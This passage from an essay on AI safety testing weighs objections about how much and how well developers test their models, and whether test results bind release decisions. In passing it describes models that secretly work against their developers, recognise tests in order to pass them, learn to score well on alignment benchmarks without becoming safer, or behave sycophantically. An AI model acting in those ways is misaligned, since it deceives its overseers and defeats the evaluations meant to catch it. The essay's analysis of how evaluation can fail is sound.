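Robinson was well placed to know how the tests and the launches fitted together, but the published extracts contain a judgement about culture rather than evidence that OpenAI skipped or misreported a particular test. OpenAI's reply is accurate as far as it goes, since the company had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both accounts can be true, because a company can stop when its tests reveal a serious problem and still move so fast that it discovers many problems late.

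### Three objections

Developers can object that evaluation is already a large part of building a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR, in an article carried by KPBS, that developers can repeatedly test a model and use the results to fix it before release. During reinforcement learning, developers also score enormous numbers of the model's answers, because the model learns from those scores. The chip survey counts debugging as verification, and under a similarly broad definition, an AI developer's share might also be high.

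But scores that a developer uses to build a model are weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 2% of prompts, and tests every version on a different sample of 500 prompts. Each version will fail 10 times on average, but about three times in four, the best of the 20 will fail five times or fewer by luck. A developer who picks that version and publishes its score will report a failure rate of 1% or less, when the true rate is 2%. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would correct the error, but it would take extra time when the company wants to release the model. In addition, most scoring during training checks whether the model succeeds at a task, which is more like the scripted flights of ACAS X than the search for near collisions. A company can therefore evaluate constantly and still do little to look for failures.

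Another objection is that AI can't be compared with chips or aircraft because there is no common measure of testing. The chip survey measures project time and engineers, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of computing power. A developer might devote 6% of its computing power and half of its staff time to safety. This is a good reason to reject any claim that AI companies test a tenth as much as chip makers.

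It doesn't show that they test enough, though. One way to judge that without a common measure is to check whether a company ran the tests it considers necessary. OpenAI reportedly left out some of its promised misuse tests in 2025. It also told the Future of Life Institute that many of its teams had the model for normal use before outside evaluators completed their safety tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports similar concerns from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Chan says that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that too little red teaming may have contributed to some of the incidents of 2026, though he didn't name a case. Companies could also solve much of the accounting problem by publishing how many people test each model, how many days they have with the final version and which planned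 tests they didn't finish.

The most serious objection is that repeating a poor test achieves very little. Suppose a test catches 20% of the models that are secretly working against their developer. If each run were an independent chance to catch them, ten runs would catch 89%. But if the other 80% pass because they recognise the test, they will pass every time, and a thousand runs will still catch only 20%. In the article KPBS carried, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside the tested setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers still don't know how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI well, and that results get less accurate as testing moves from single models to groups of agents.

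Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, applies this to loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. She points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. When a developer reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or just taught it to do well on them. She worries that plans for outside auditors are moving faster than the science, because companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check.

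This is a strong argument against repeating today's tests more often, but a weak one against spending more on testing. Inventing better tests takes skilled people and time, which developers seem to lack most. Some of the missing tests were also possible with current knowledge. OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy, and Apollo Research could not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had.

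### Which complaint is best supported?

People who say that AI companies don't test enough may mean that the companies put in too little effort, run the wrong tests, or don't have to act on the results when they decide whether to release a model. The evidence is better for some of these complaints than for others.

The evidence that AI developers test too little is good on some points and missing on others. Outside evaluators have often had only days with a new model, and OpenAI's staff got broad access to one model before outside evaluators had finished testing it. Companies don't publish how much testing they do in total. It may be a large amount, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

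There is better evidence that developers run the wrong tests than that they spend too little on testing, and they admit much of it themselves. Anthropic told investors that a model's ability to recognise a test is a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments. For some dangers, though, "wrong" is harsh, because no right test exists yet and developers are using the best methods available.

The complaint that test results don't bind the release decision has the strongest support, because much of the evidence is in the companies' own policies. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group that advises them on safety. The institute couldn't establish which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without top management's agreement. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier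 pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the same problem in the written policies of 12 developers. Their commitments were so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median policy scored about 18%, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores are understandable in a young field. They also calculate that a company could reach 54% just by adopting the best practices its competitors already use, so a large part of the gap is not due to unsolved scientific problems.

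The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test result can stop a release when the company wants it to. It doesn't show that the result was binding, because OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests, judged the model and was free to release it anyway. A binding result would need a limit the developer states before the test and someone with the authority to enforce it. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

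Making results binding could also reduce the amount of testing. If a bad result delays a release, a developer under pressure has a reason to run fewer tests, choose easier ones or avoid testing where it expects problems. Boeing had a similar incentive to rate a mistaken activation of MCAS as only "major". A rule that stops a release after a failed test would therefore also have to specify the required tests and let someone outside the company add to them.
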